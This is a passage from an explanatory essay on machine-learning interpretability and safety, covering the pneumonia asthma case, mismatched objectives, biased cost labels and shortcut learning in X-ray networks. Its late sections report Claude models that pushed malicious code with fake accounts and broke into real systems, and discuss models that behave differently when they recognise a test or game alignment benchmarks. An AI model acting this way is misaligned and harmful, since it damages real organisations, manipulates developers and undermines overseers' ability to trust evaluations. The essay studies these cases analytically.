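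1. It learns the single-feature curves by *gradient boosting*. It fits a very small decision tree to the errors that the model is still making, adds the result to the curve for that feature, and repeats this many times across the features.
2. It holds these curves fixed and searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter together. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs.
3. It fits terms for the most important pairs. The pneumonia model has ten, a number that the researchers chose by repeatedly training on part of the training data and scoring on the rest.
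4. It shifts each term up or down so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adjusts the baseline to compensate.

The researchers repeated the process on 100 random resamples of the training data, a technique called *bagging* that reduces overfitting. They drew error bars to show how much each curve varied between resamples.

The finished model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and one for each of the ten pairs. These are the test results:

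| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 |

The GA2M beat random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret, but the differences are small. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the GA2M would rank about 14 more correctly than logistic regression would. The table has no neural network, but if the old network's AUC were 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, it would be about 0.86, close to the GA2M's.

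Much of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided continuous measurements into bands, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the same bands, its AUC dropped by about 0.01.

### From risk scores to a probability

Caruana and colleagues round the average risk of death to 10%. The odds are then 0.1/0.9, and the natural logarithm of this is −2.197, which serves as the baseline. Suppose that a patient has a temperature above 41.5 °C, which adds about one point, and that all the other terms come to zero:

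log odds = −2.197 + 1 = −1.197

probability = 1 / (1 + e^1.197) ≈ 0.23

One extra point raises the predicted risk from 10% to about 23%. If the patient is also 86 years old, the age term adds 0.35 and the risk becomes 30%. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, the age term is −0.27 and the risk is 19%.

An extra point always multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on where the patient starts. It raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 0.7% only to 1.8%. A doctor reading the graphs therefore needs the patient's total score to judge how much a single term matters.

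The paper shows the asthma term as a graph without stating its value. If asthma subtracted half a point, for example, the predicted risk for the feverish 86-year-old would fall from 30% to 21%. The test score doesn't reveal this problem, just as it didn't for the classifier that relied on snow to spot wolves.

### What the new model revealed

The GA2M learned the same asthma pattern as the models of the 1990s. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients may also have received earlier and more aggressive care. They write that they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

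These two terms are better support than the asthma rule for the decision to reject the network. The team had feared patterns that nobody had noticed, and twenty years later a readable model revealed two candidates in the same data. Caruana believes that the old network had learned them as well, but this is again an inference. The evidence that the patterns come from better treatment is even weaker than for asthma. Alongside asthma and chest pain, the 2015 paper lists chronic lung disease, but both of Caruana's 2017 accounts list heart disease instead.

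The chest pain term also shows how much a reader depends on accurate labels. The "history of chest pain" in Caruana and colleagues' paper seems to be the variable that Cooper and colleagues listed in 1997 as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself often causes. Such pain might well make someone see a doctor sooner, but a hospital would have less reason to treat it as a long-standing danger like asthma. The 1997 list also has systolic blood pressure where the 2015 list has diastolic, and a value that is normal for one can be alarming for the other.

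Some of the other graphs revealed quirks in how the hospitals' data had been recorded. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. The recorded value was zero for 91% of patients.

The age curve was harder to interpret. Risk jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86, and it seemed to drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They attribute the drop after 100 to overfitting, since the data contained very few people that old. Like Lipton, they warn against reading the curves as causal, since adding or removing a related feature can change them. They needed other evidence to test their explanations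 of the age curve.

The pneumonia model's small size also helped. The same paper describes a GA2M that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers presented only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. This is a reasonable way to explain a single prediction, but it could easily miss a term like the one for asthma, which would be dangerous because it lowers the predicted risk.

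### The proposed repair

Caruana and colleagues propose two ways to repair the asthma term. The first is to delete it, which sets its contribution to zero. In our example, this would raise the predicted risk for the 86-year-old with asthma from 21% back to 30%. Because every term is centred on zero, deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. The second way is to have an expert redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

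Deleting the term is simpler, but it treats asthma as harmless when the doctors considered it dangerous. Redrawing the term could reflect their view, but someone would have to decide how many points to add, and records of patients who all received hospital care are poor evidence for choosing that number. Caruana and colleagues don't suggest a number or report test results for a repaired model.

Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. The model could still learn part of the pattern from related features, such as wheezing, but developers would no longer be able to see the problem and would find it harder to correct. He recommends keeping asthma in the data and editing the model after training. Deleting the asthma term does not remove every trace of asthma, however, because one of the model's 46 variables is the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma counts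 towards it.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises the repair on other grounds, arguing that the researchers should have pointed out that the model was answering the wrong question instead of patching its weights. Caruana had come close to saying this in 2017, writing that an insurer could better forecast how much money to set aside for patients' care with a model that keeps the asthma term, but that a hospital deciding whom to admit would need to change that term.

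## What kind of error the asthma pattern is

Asthmatic patients in the pneumonia database died less often than others, so a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients should give them a lower risk. But the Pittsburgh team wanted to know which patients would survive at home. Its models had a *mismatched objective*, a measurable substitute for the real goal that differs from it in important cases.

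### The assumption behind the models

Cooper and colleagues knew about the gap, and in 1997 they stated their assumption that low-risk hospital patients "would also have a very low probability of death if treated at home". They had little choice, because the company that compiled the database wanted to compare death rates between hospitals and so recorded only admitted patients. The ideal data would come from a trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random. Cooper and colleagues thought this would be unethical, because it would send home some severely ill patients who would have done better in hospital. They said that the models would eventually need testing as aids to real decisions, for instance by giving only some doctors access to one and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

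Two details of the data widened the gap a little. The researchers counted patients as survivors if the hospital discharged or transferred them, or if they were still alive there after 60 days, so a patient who died at home the day after discharge counted as a survivor. The records also gave each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone doesn't have these findings yet, and some of them may reflect treatment that had already begun.

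### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 people have pneumonia and 1,000 of them also have asthma. The death rates in this table are invented:

| Group | Patients | Death rate in hospital | Death rate at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 5% | 25% |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 11% | 13% |

Hospital records contain only the death rates in hospital. With enough records, a model would learn those rates exactly, and no other model that uses only whether a patient has asthma could predict hospital deaths better.

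Now suppose that the hospital wants to treat 1,000 patients at home and picks those with the lowest predicted risk, who are the asthmatics. At home 250 of them die, compared with 50 in hospital, so the policy causes 200 extra deaths. If the hospital had picked 1,000 patients without asthma, 130 would have died instead of 110, which is 20 extra deaths. The model's predictions of hospital deaths are perfectly accurate, but by using them this way the hospital sends home the patients who benefit most from hospital treatment.

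A test set would not reveal the problem, because the test patients were in hospital too. The example is exaggerated in that the real models used many variables, so using them would not have sent all asthmatics home. The asthma term would have lowered each asthmatic's predicted risk and put some of them below the cut-off.

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses the pneumonia case and describes such a model's prediction as the risk "under current care". The paper identifies the same problem in QRISK3, which doctors in the United Kingdom use to decide who should take statins. QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers ignored that some patients started statins during those years. A person may therefore have a low predicted risk because similar people went on to take statins, and that would not justify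 withholding the drug.

### Other errors that look similar

The asthma link would have kept predicting hospital deaths for as long as hospitals treated asthmatics in the same way. This distinguishes it from a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails where people will use the model, such as the snow in the wolf pictures, which leads the classifier to mistake a dog in snow for a wolf. The asthma link might have failed for patients sent home, but only because the model's advice had changed their treatment. Researchers can expose the snow problem by testing the classifier on photographs from elsewhere, whereas data from other hospitals would have confirmed the asthma link if those hospitals also gave asthmatics prompt and aggressive care.

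*Confounding by treatment* is the distortion of a risk estimate that arises when some patients receive more or better care than others. If the doctors were right about intensive care, this confounding explains the asthma link. But an objective can be mismatched without it. If hospitals had given every patient identical care and asthmatics had benefited more from it, the death rates in the table could be the same, and sending asthmatics home would be just as harmful.

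The word "confounding" is also a little imprecise here. A standard example of confounding, from van Geloven and colleagues, is PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives a five-year risk of 15%. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk drops to 11%. This is likely because people on the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include. That history is a *confounder* because it leads to both the prescription and heart disease. Intensive care, by contrast, is a *mediator*, a step on the path from asthma to survival, because asthma prompts the care and the care prevents death.

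A *change of population* occurs when a model is applied to different kinds of people from those in its training data. This also affected the pneumonia project to some extent, because patients whom doctors had treated at home never entered the database. In the worked example, however, the 10,000 patients are the same people throughout, and all the harm comes from moving some of them.

The *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and a badly chosen label is a common cause of a mismatched objective. Death was a sensible label for the pneumonia project, but the researchers could observe it only under hospital treatment. A developer can also choose a good label but weight the errors badly. Ambrosino and colleagues did this at first, when they treated a missed death as no worse than a false alarm.

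Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, attribute the asthma pattern to inadequate features because the model had no variable for the care that asthmatics received. They treat this as a separate problem from wrong objectives and changes of population. They suggest adding a variable for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and expect that the retrained model would then show asthma raising the risk. This could help if much of the asthmatics' advantage came from care before admission. But the new model would still predict deaths in hospital, and if nearly all asthmatics went to intensive care, the records would contain too few asthmatics treated elsewhere to show what happens without it.

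### An insurer and a cholesterol drug

The asthma term suits the insurer in Caruana's example because the insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they will actually get. Caruana concludes that whether a learned model is right or wrong depends on what people use it for. This fits the definition of a mismatched objective, which concerns the relation between an objective and a use. The insurer and the hospital could have the same model, with the same confounding by treatment, and only the hospital would have a mismatched objective. The insurer would have one too if it began refusing to pay for asthmatics' intensive care on the ground that they are low-risk.

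Doshi-Velez and Kim's cholesterol example is harder to classify. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drug A lowers cholesterol by 40% in people who take it, but half of patients stop. Drug B lowers it by 30%, and 90% of patients keep taking it. If those who stop get no benefit, the average reduction is 20% for A and 27% for B. A system trained on patients who took their pills would recommend A. This resembles the pneumonia case, because the system predicts outcomes under a condition that the patients it is used for may not meet.

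If the developers had instead measured cholesterol in everyone with a prescription, the data would reflect the patients who stopped taking their medication, and the system would recommend B. So the aim of controlling cholesterol may or may not leave out adherence, depending on whose cholesterol the developers measured, which Doshi-Velez and Kim don't specify. Even measuring everyone with a prescription might leave the objective mismatched in another way, since doctors lower cholesterol mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

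### Health-care cost as a stand-in for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a badly chosen label in a commercial algorithm that affected millions of American patients. Hospitals used the algorithm to find people for programmes that offer more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The developers had trained the algorithm on insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Sicker people generally cost more, so cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for need.

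The researchers compared the scores with what later happened to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm looked unbiased when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But it looked biased when judged by health, because Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

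The two results are compatible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors among the possible reasons. They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

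The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores and medical records by race, and they found its cause because they knew that the label was cost. They did not need an explanation of how the algorithm turned claims into scores. Even an entirely correct explanation could have made the algorithm look harmless, since it would have shown sensible ways of predicting cost.

They also trained new models on different labels. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with the top group accounting for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Doctors' judgement had made much less difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had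 picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, although HealthExec reports 84%.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records of both the stand-in and something much closer to the goal, so they could measure the difference between them. The pneumonia team could not have found its problem this way, because the 1997 database had no deaths at home to compare with the predictions. Even the better label in the cost case depends on the untested assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the extra help.

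### Whether asthma is dangerous without hospital care

The worked example assumes that asthmatics with pneumonia do badly at home. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that these patients are at much higher risk outside hospital, but cite no study. A direct test would be hard because doctors can't leave seriously ill asthmatics untreated. The existing studies mostly compare patients who were receiving care, and many concern other infections.

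*Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* reports that, in a national cohort, people with both asthma and pneumonia died at 1.56 times the rate of people without asthma after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.70). For people with asthma but no pneumonia, the ratio was 1.02. This seems to support the doctors, but the comparison group appears to be people without asthma in general, not pneumonia patients without asthma, so pneumonia alone may explain the excess deaths.

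Studies of hospital patients often find the same pattern as the pneumonia models. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* found that in the United States in 2009, asthmatics in hospital were less likely than other patients to need a ventilator or to die. Asthmatics also made up 26% of the adults in hospital but 7.7% of adults in the country. This may be because asthma makes influenza worse, or because doctors admit asthmatics with milder illness. In the second case, asthmatics would look safer in hospital data even if their treatment were no better. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a similar *selection* effect among heart patients, where obesity seems to protect against death, perhaps because thinner patients have other, more dangerous causes of heart disease.

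The evidence on milder illness is mixed. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* cites an influenza study by Myles and colleagues in which asthmatics had pneumonia on admission as often as other patients and showed signs of severe breathing trouble more often. Myles and colleagues concluded that hospitals had not used a lower threshold for admitting asthmatics, and that steroids taken before admission explained part of the asthmatics' advantage. In the American data, however, asthmatics had pneumonia on admission less often than others, so milder illness could partly explain their advantage there.

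A patient's risk may also depend heavily on whether their asthma is stable. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports on people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. After adjustment, those with stable asthma died within 28 days at 0.65 times the rate of those without asthma (0.44 to 0.97). For patients having an acute attack, the odds of dying in intensive care were about four times those of patients without asthma, though the estimate is very imprecise (1.35 to 11.97). The pneumonia database recorded asthma only as "yes" or "no", so the asthma term averaged over patients who may have had very different risks.

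COVID-19 provides some evidence that intensive care is not the whole explanation. *The Risk of COVID-19 Related Hospitalsation, Intensive Care Unit Admission and Mortality* pools studies that adjusted for at least one other illness. The odds of death were 0.83 times as high with asthma as without (0.71 to 0.96), but the result lost statistical significance when the researchers left out one study. Asthmatics were no more likely to enter intensive care (odds ratio 0.75, 0.55 to 1.02). *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* reports an odds ratio for death of 0.73 among hospital patients in Spain. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, which pools seven studies, finds no clear difference (0.87, 0.68 to 1.10).

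The nearest thing to evidence about home care is *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases*, which followed 473 people with pneumonia who also had asthma, chronic bronchitis or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. More than half never went into hospital, and only ten of the 473 died within 30 days. The low number of deaths is reassuring, but doctors had presumably kept the mildest cases at home, and the figure doesn't separate asthma from the other diseases.

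These studies make it more believable that asthmatics in hospital had a lower risk of death, and less certain that intensive care was the only reason. None of them measures the risk to asthmatics who stay at home when a doctor would normally admit them. The doctors' belief that this risk is high remains plausible, especially for someone having an asthma attack. But the objection to the model doesn't depend on that belief being correct. The team could not tell from the hospital records whether asthmatics would be safe at home, so they would have had no good reason to trust the model's advice even if it had turned out to be harmless.

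### When harm improves the score

If a hospital had acted on the model in the worked example, the model's accuracy would have fallen. With everyone in hospital, its AUC is 0.53, counting ties as half, which is low because the model has only one feature. Once the asthmatics are at home and dying at a rate of 25%, the model still ranks them as the safest patients, and the AUC falls to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The prediction of low risk becomes false because the hospital responds to it by withdrawing the care that had kept the risk low.

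Harm does not always show up in this way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months. It then treats only the patients with good prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

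Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. With slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. When the hospital starts using the model, the patients with fast-growing tumours lose radiotherapy and 20 more of them die within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. These patients already had the worse forecast, so their extra deaths make it easier to tell survivors from those who die. In the pneumonia example, the patients who lose treatment have the better forecast, so their deaths lower the AUC.

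Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start using it, and *harmful* if some group then has worse outcomes than before. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one. They leave more complicated cases to future work, such as a hospital that already varied its treatment from patient to patient.

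Conversely, if doctors give extra treatment to patients with a high predicted risk and save many of them, the AUC may fall because the model has been useful. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would be making a mistake. Calibration is not a safe guide either. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after its introduction, the model has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect.

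They criticise US and European drug regulators for planning to monitor mainly predictive performance once a medical model is in use, and want hospitals to also track treatment decisions and patient outcomes. Counting deaths in each group before and after the change would have revealed the harm in both the pneumonia and radiotherapy examples, although in a real hospital other changes over the same period could distort the comparison.

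## Safety: failures that testing cannot list

Counting deaths after a hospital adopts a model reveals harm only once patients have suffered it, so people would rather find dangerous behaviour beforehand. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that testing alone cannot do this for a complex task, because nobody can list every situation in which a system may fail. Trying every possible input may be infeasible, and people may not be able to flag every bad output. A system can therefore pass its tests and still have failures that nobody knows about.

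In the asthma case, the difficulty that mattered was flagging bad outputs, because a low predicted risk would have looked right for the asthmatics in the test set.

### Seventy trillion patients

The pneumonia data had 46 features. If each were only yes or no, the number of different possible patients would be

2^46 = 70,368,744,177,664

or about 70 trillion. The 14,199 patients in the data could cover at most one in five billion of these. The real number of possible patients is larger still, since age and blood pressure take many values.

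This comparison makes testing look worse than it is, because a test can estimate how often a model fails without covering all 70 trillion combinations, most of which will never turn up in a hospital. Suppose a model made no dangerous errors on the 4,352 test patients. If its true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^4352, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.07%. The team could then be fairly confident that the model makes dangerous errors for fewer than about 7 in 10,000 similar patients.

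But that still allows for almost 700 dangerous errors per million patients, and the test doesn't show which patients would be affected. Those patients could all belong to one small group. If one patient in a thousand were pregnant, for instance, the test set would contain about four pregnant women, too few to show much about how the model performs for them.

A doctor can check a readable model without testing it on every possible patient. The GA2M that Caruana and colleagues trained on these data adds up 56 terms, so 56 graphs determine its prediction for each of the 70 trillion possible patients, including those no hospital has seen. A doctor who reads the asthma graph learns how that term affects the prediction for every asthmatic. The doctor may still miss a rare combination of illnesses that is more dangerous than the model predicts, but can at least work out its prediction for that combination.

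A local post-hoc explanation covers only one prediction, so reading a LIME explanation for every patient in the test set would reveal little about patients unlike any of them. The safety argument therefore supports models that people can read as a whole much more strongly than it supports explanations of single predictions.

The need for interpretability also depends on what someone wants to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a range of questions about a self-driving car. One is whether particular sensor inputs make the car leave the road by 10 cm, which engineers can test by simulating those inputs. Another is whether the car drives safely in cities, where no one has listed everything that safe driving involves. The argument for interpretability applies to the second question, but a large driving network doesn't have a set of 56 graphs that someone could inspect.

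### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Testing misses some failures even when the test set includes plenty of the relevant cases. This happens when the test set has the same flaw as the training data, as with the wolves in the snow, and adding more test cases from the same source doesn't help.

Chest X-rays provide a well-documented example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined whether a neural network that finds pneumonia on X-rays would work in hospitals that had not supplied its training images. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained the same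 type of network on different sets of images and scored each version by its AUC:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, much higher than its score at either hospital alone. This is possible because the AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative image, and the two can come from different hospitals. In the full collection, about 73% of pairs match a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative. A model that uses only the hospital to rank images gets all of these right, gets about 2% of pairs wrong and ties on the remaining 25%. Ties count as half, so its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. Zech and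 colleagues tried such a model on the test set, and it scored 0.861 without using any medical information from the images. A doctor at Mount Sinai only needs to tell Mount Sinai patients apart, so the relevant score is 0.805.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To test whether a pneumonia network would use the hospital as a clue, they built artificial datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one dataset the rate was the same at both hospitals, and in others it was roughly ten times as high at one as at the other. The unequal rates raised the network's score on new images from the two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. Since the researchers had changed little except the rates, this is strong evidence that the network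 was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

The drop in Indiana is harder to measure. Only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The network trained on both hospitals also scored highest of the three in Indiana, so the extra data may have helped it there even though the pooled test overstated its performance.

### What explanations added in the COVID-19 case

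COVID-19 led to a more extreme version of the problem, because developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then separates the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published ones. Their data consisted of 408 positive images, collected from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian images, where both groups came from one region, also did badly elsewhere.

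DeGrave and colleagues then turned to saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the image edges, arrows drawn on the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To check whether the letters mattered, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also moved the area around the collarbone to the top edge of the image, which raised the predicted odds. The networks seemed to rely on how the patient was positioned.

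The positioning result is the best evidence here that explanations are useful. The difference in positioning was similar in both datasets, so a network that relied on it could keep part of its score on the other hospitals' images. The same could be true of a patient's sex, which networks can detect from an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues estimate that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease, and conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before using such models.

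That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Zech and colleagues found a similar fault mainly by testing the network elsewhere and by varying the pneumonia rates. In the COVID-19 study, the maps suggested what to look at, but it took an experiment to show that the letters changed the prediction. A map that highlights the lungs would not show whether the network was responding to disease or to some difference in how the scanner records lungs.

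Later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described networks that each look for one known shortcut. These networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists put together, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, shares its name with the Valencian collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images. In that study, networks did find shortcuts after the researchers added negatives from another collection. Finding no shortcuts in a dataset therefore rules out only the ones that someone thought to look for.

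*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) says that the problem isn't specific to COVID-19 or to older types of network, and that more data does not necessarily help. It offers developers a free tool that checks a collection of X-rays and picks out images for a person to review. The tool is a remedy for shortcuts that doesn't involve explaining a model.

### Tests that a model can recognise

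Language models are neural networks that generate text, and developers now also use them as agents that run programs and browse the internet. If a network can tell which hospital an X-ray came from, a language model may be able to tell whether a request comes from a test. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about how it will behave in use, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

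An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell evaluation awareness from real improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts, used fake accounts to press the developer to approve it. When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were in a test. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the drop in attacks, and either one would lower the attack rate.

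A tester can help to separate the two by changing the cues, for example by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target is a real person with no connection to the test. If the attack rate stayed the same, the model's behaviour would probably not depend on treating the scenario as a test, although the model might treat the new information as part of the test too.

The opposite mistake is also dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that attacks only when told it is in a simulation can therefore still harm real systems, though a developer might not worry about it.

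These cases also show how hard it can be to find failures that have already happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of records, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious. No person could have read that many records, so the result depends on how well the automated search works.

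### How far current evidence rules out misalignment

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and undiscovered. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how the company trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. In two of the four claims, the report calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

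Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt that these are. If earlier models also recognised their tests, their good record and the assessment of the current models could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also acknowledges that misalignment that appears only in some contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The overall argument also includes the claim that the company has considered enough kinds of threat, which again raises the problem of making a complete list.

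METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

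The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement with Anthropic may also not hold for later models, because limited capabilities are no longer reassuring once models improve. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on much more internal data and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

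Better benchmarks might not solve this problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether it has only learned to game the benchmark.

This seems like a good reason to look inside a model, but only some kinds of explanation would help. A method like LIME works from a model's outputs, so it would describe only how the model behaves in the test. A model's own written account of its reasons is another output and has the same weakness. A useful explanation would have to show what the network computes, accurately enough to reveal behaviour that the tests never triggered. This is the most demanding form of premise 3 of the argument from incompleteness.

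### Aircraft and drugs

Critics of the safety argument can point out that people already trust many things that nobody can test in every situation. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Drug regulators ask for trials that show a drug works and is acceptably safe, then monitor patients for side effects. Aircraft passengers rely on tests and safety records without understanding the software. If such evidence is good enough for drugs and aircraft, it is unclear why a model that has done well in trials should also need an explanation.

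The drug example is stronger than the aircraft example. Engineers understand how an aircraft works, even if its passengers don't, and can calculate how it will behave in conditions that nobody has flown through. For some drugs, nobody had that understanding, and doctors were still right to prescribe them. Trials also can't exclude rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Regulators accept this because monitoring can detect harms that the trial missed.

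The usual reply is that testing and monitoring work well in settings that are stable and well understood. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in the trial and in the pharmacy, and human bodies change very little from one decade to the next. Aircraft collision avoidance, which Doshi-Velez and Kim say does not need explanation, is a narrow task whose failures people tend to notice. The chest X-ray networks were in a less stable setting, because hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and even the letters they put on images. A hospital could still test such a network on its own patients and repeat the test when it buys a new scanner.

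It is much harder to treat a general-purpose language model this way. Developers replace models within months, users give them tasks that no tester anticipated, and a model, unlike a tablet, may recognise that it is being tested. Monitoring also protects less if a single failure could be catastrophic, since it works by learning from failures. Still, the reply shows only that testing and monitoring are insufficient for these models, not that anyone can yet explain the models well enough to fill the gap. Until someone can, a developer who takes the argument seriously has reason to restrict what such a model is allowed to do.

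## Ethics: auditing a lending model for discrimination

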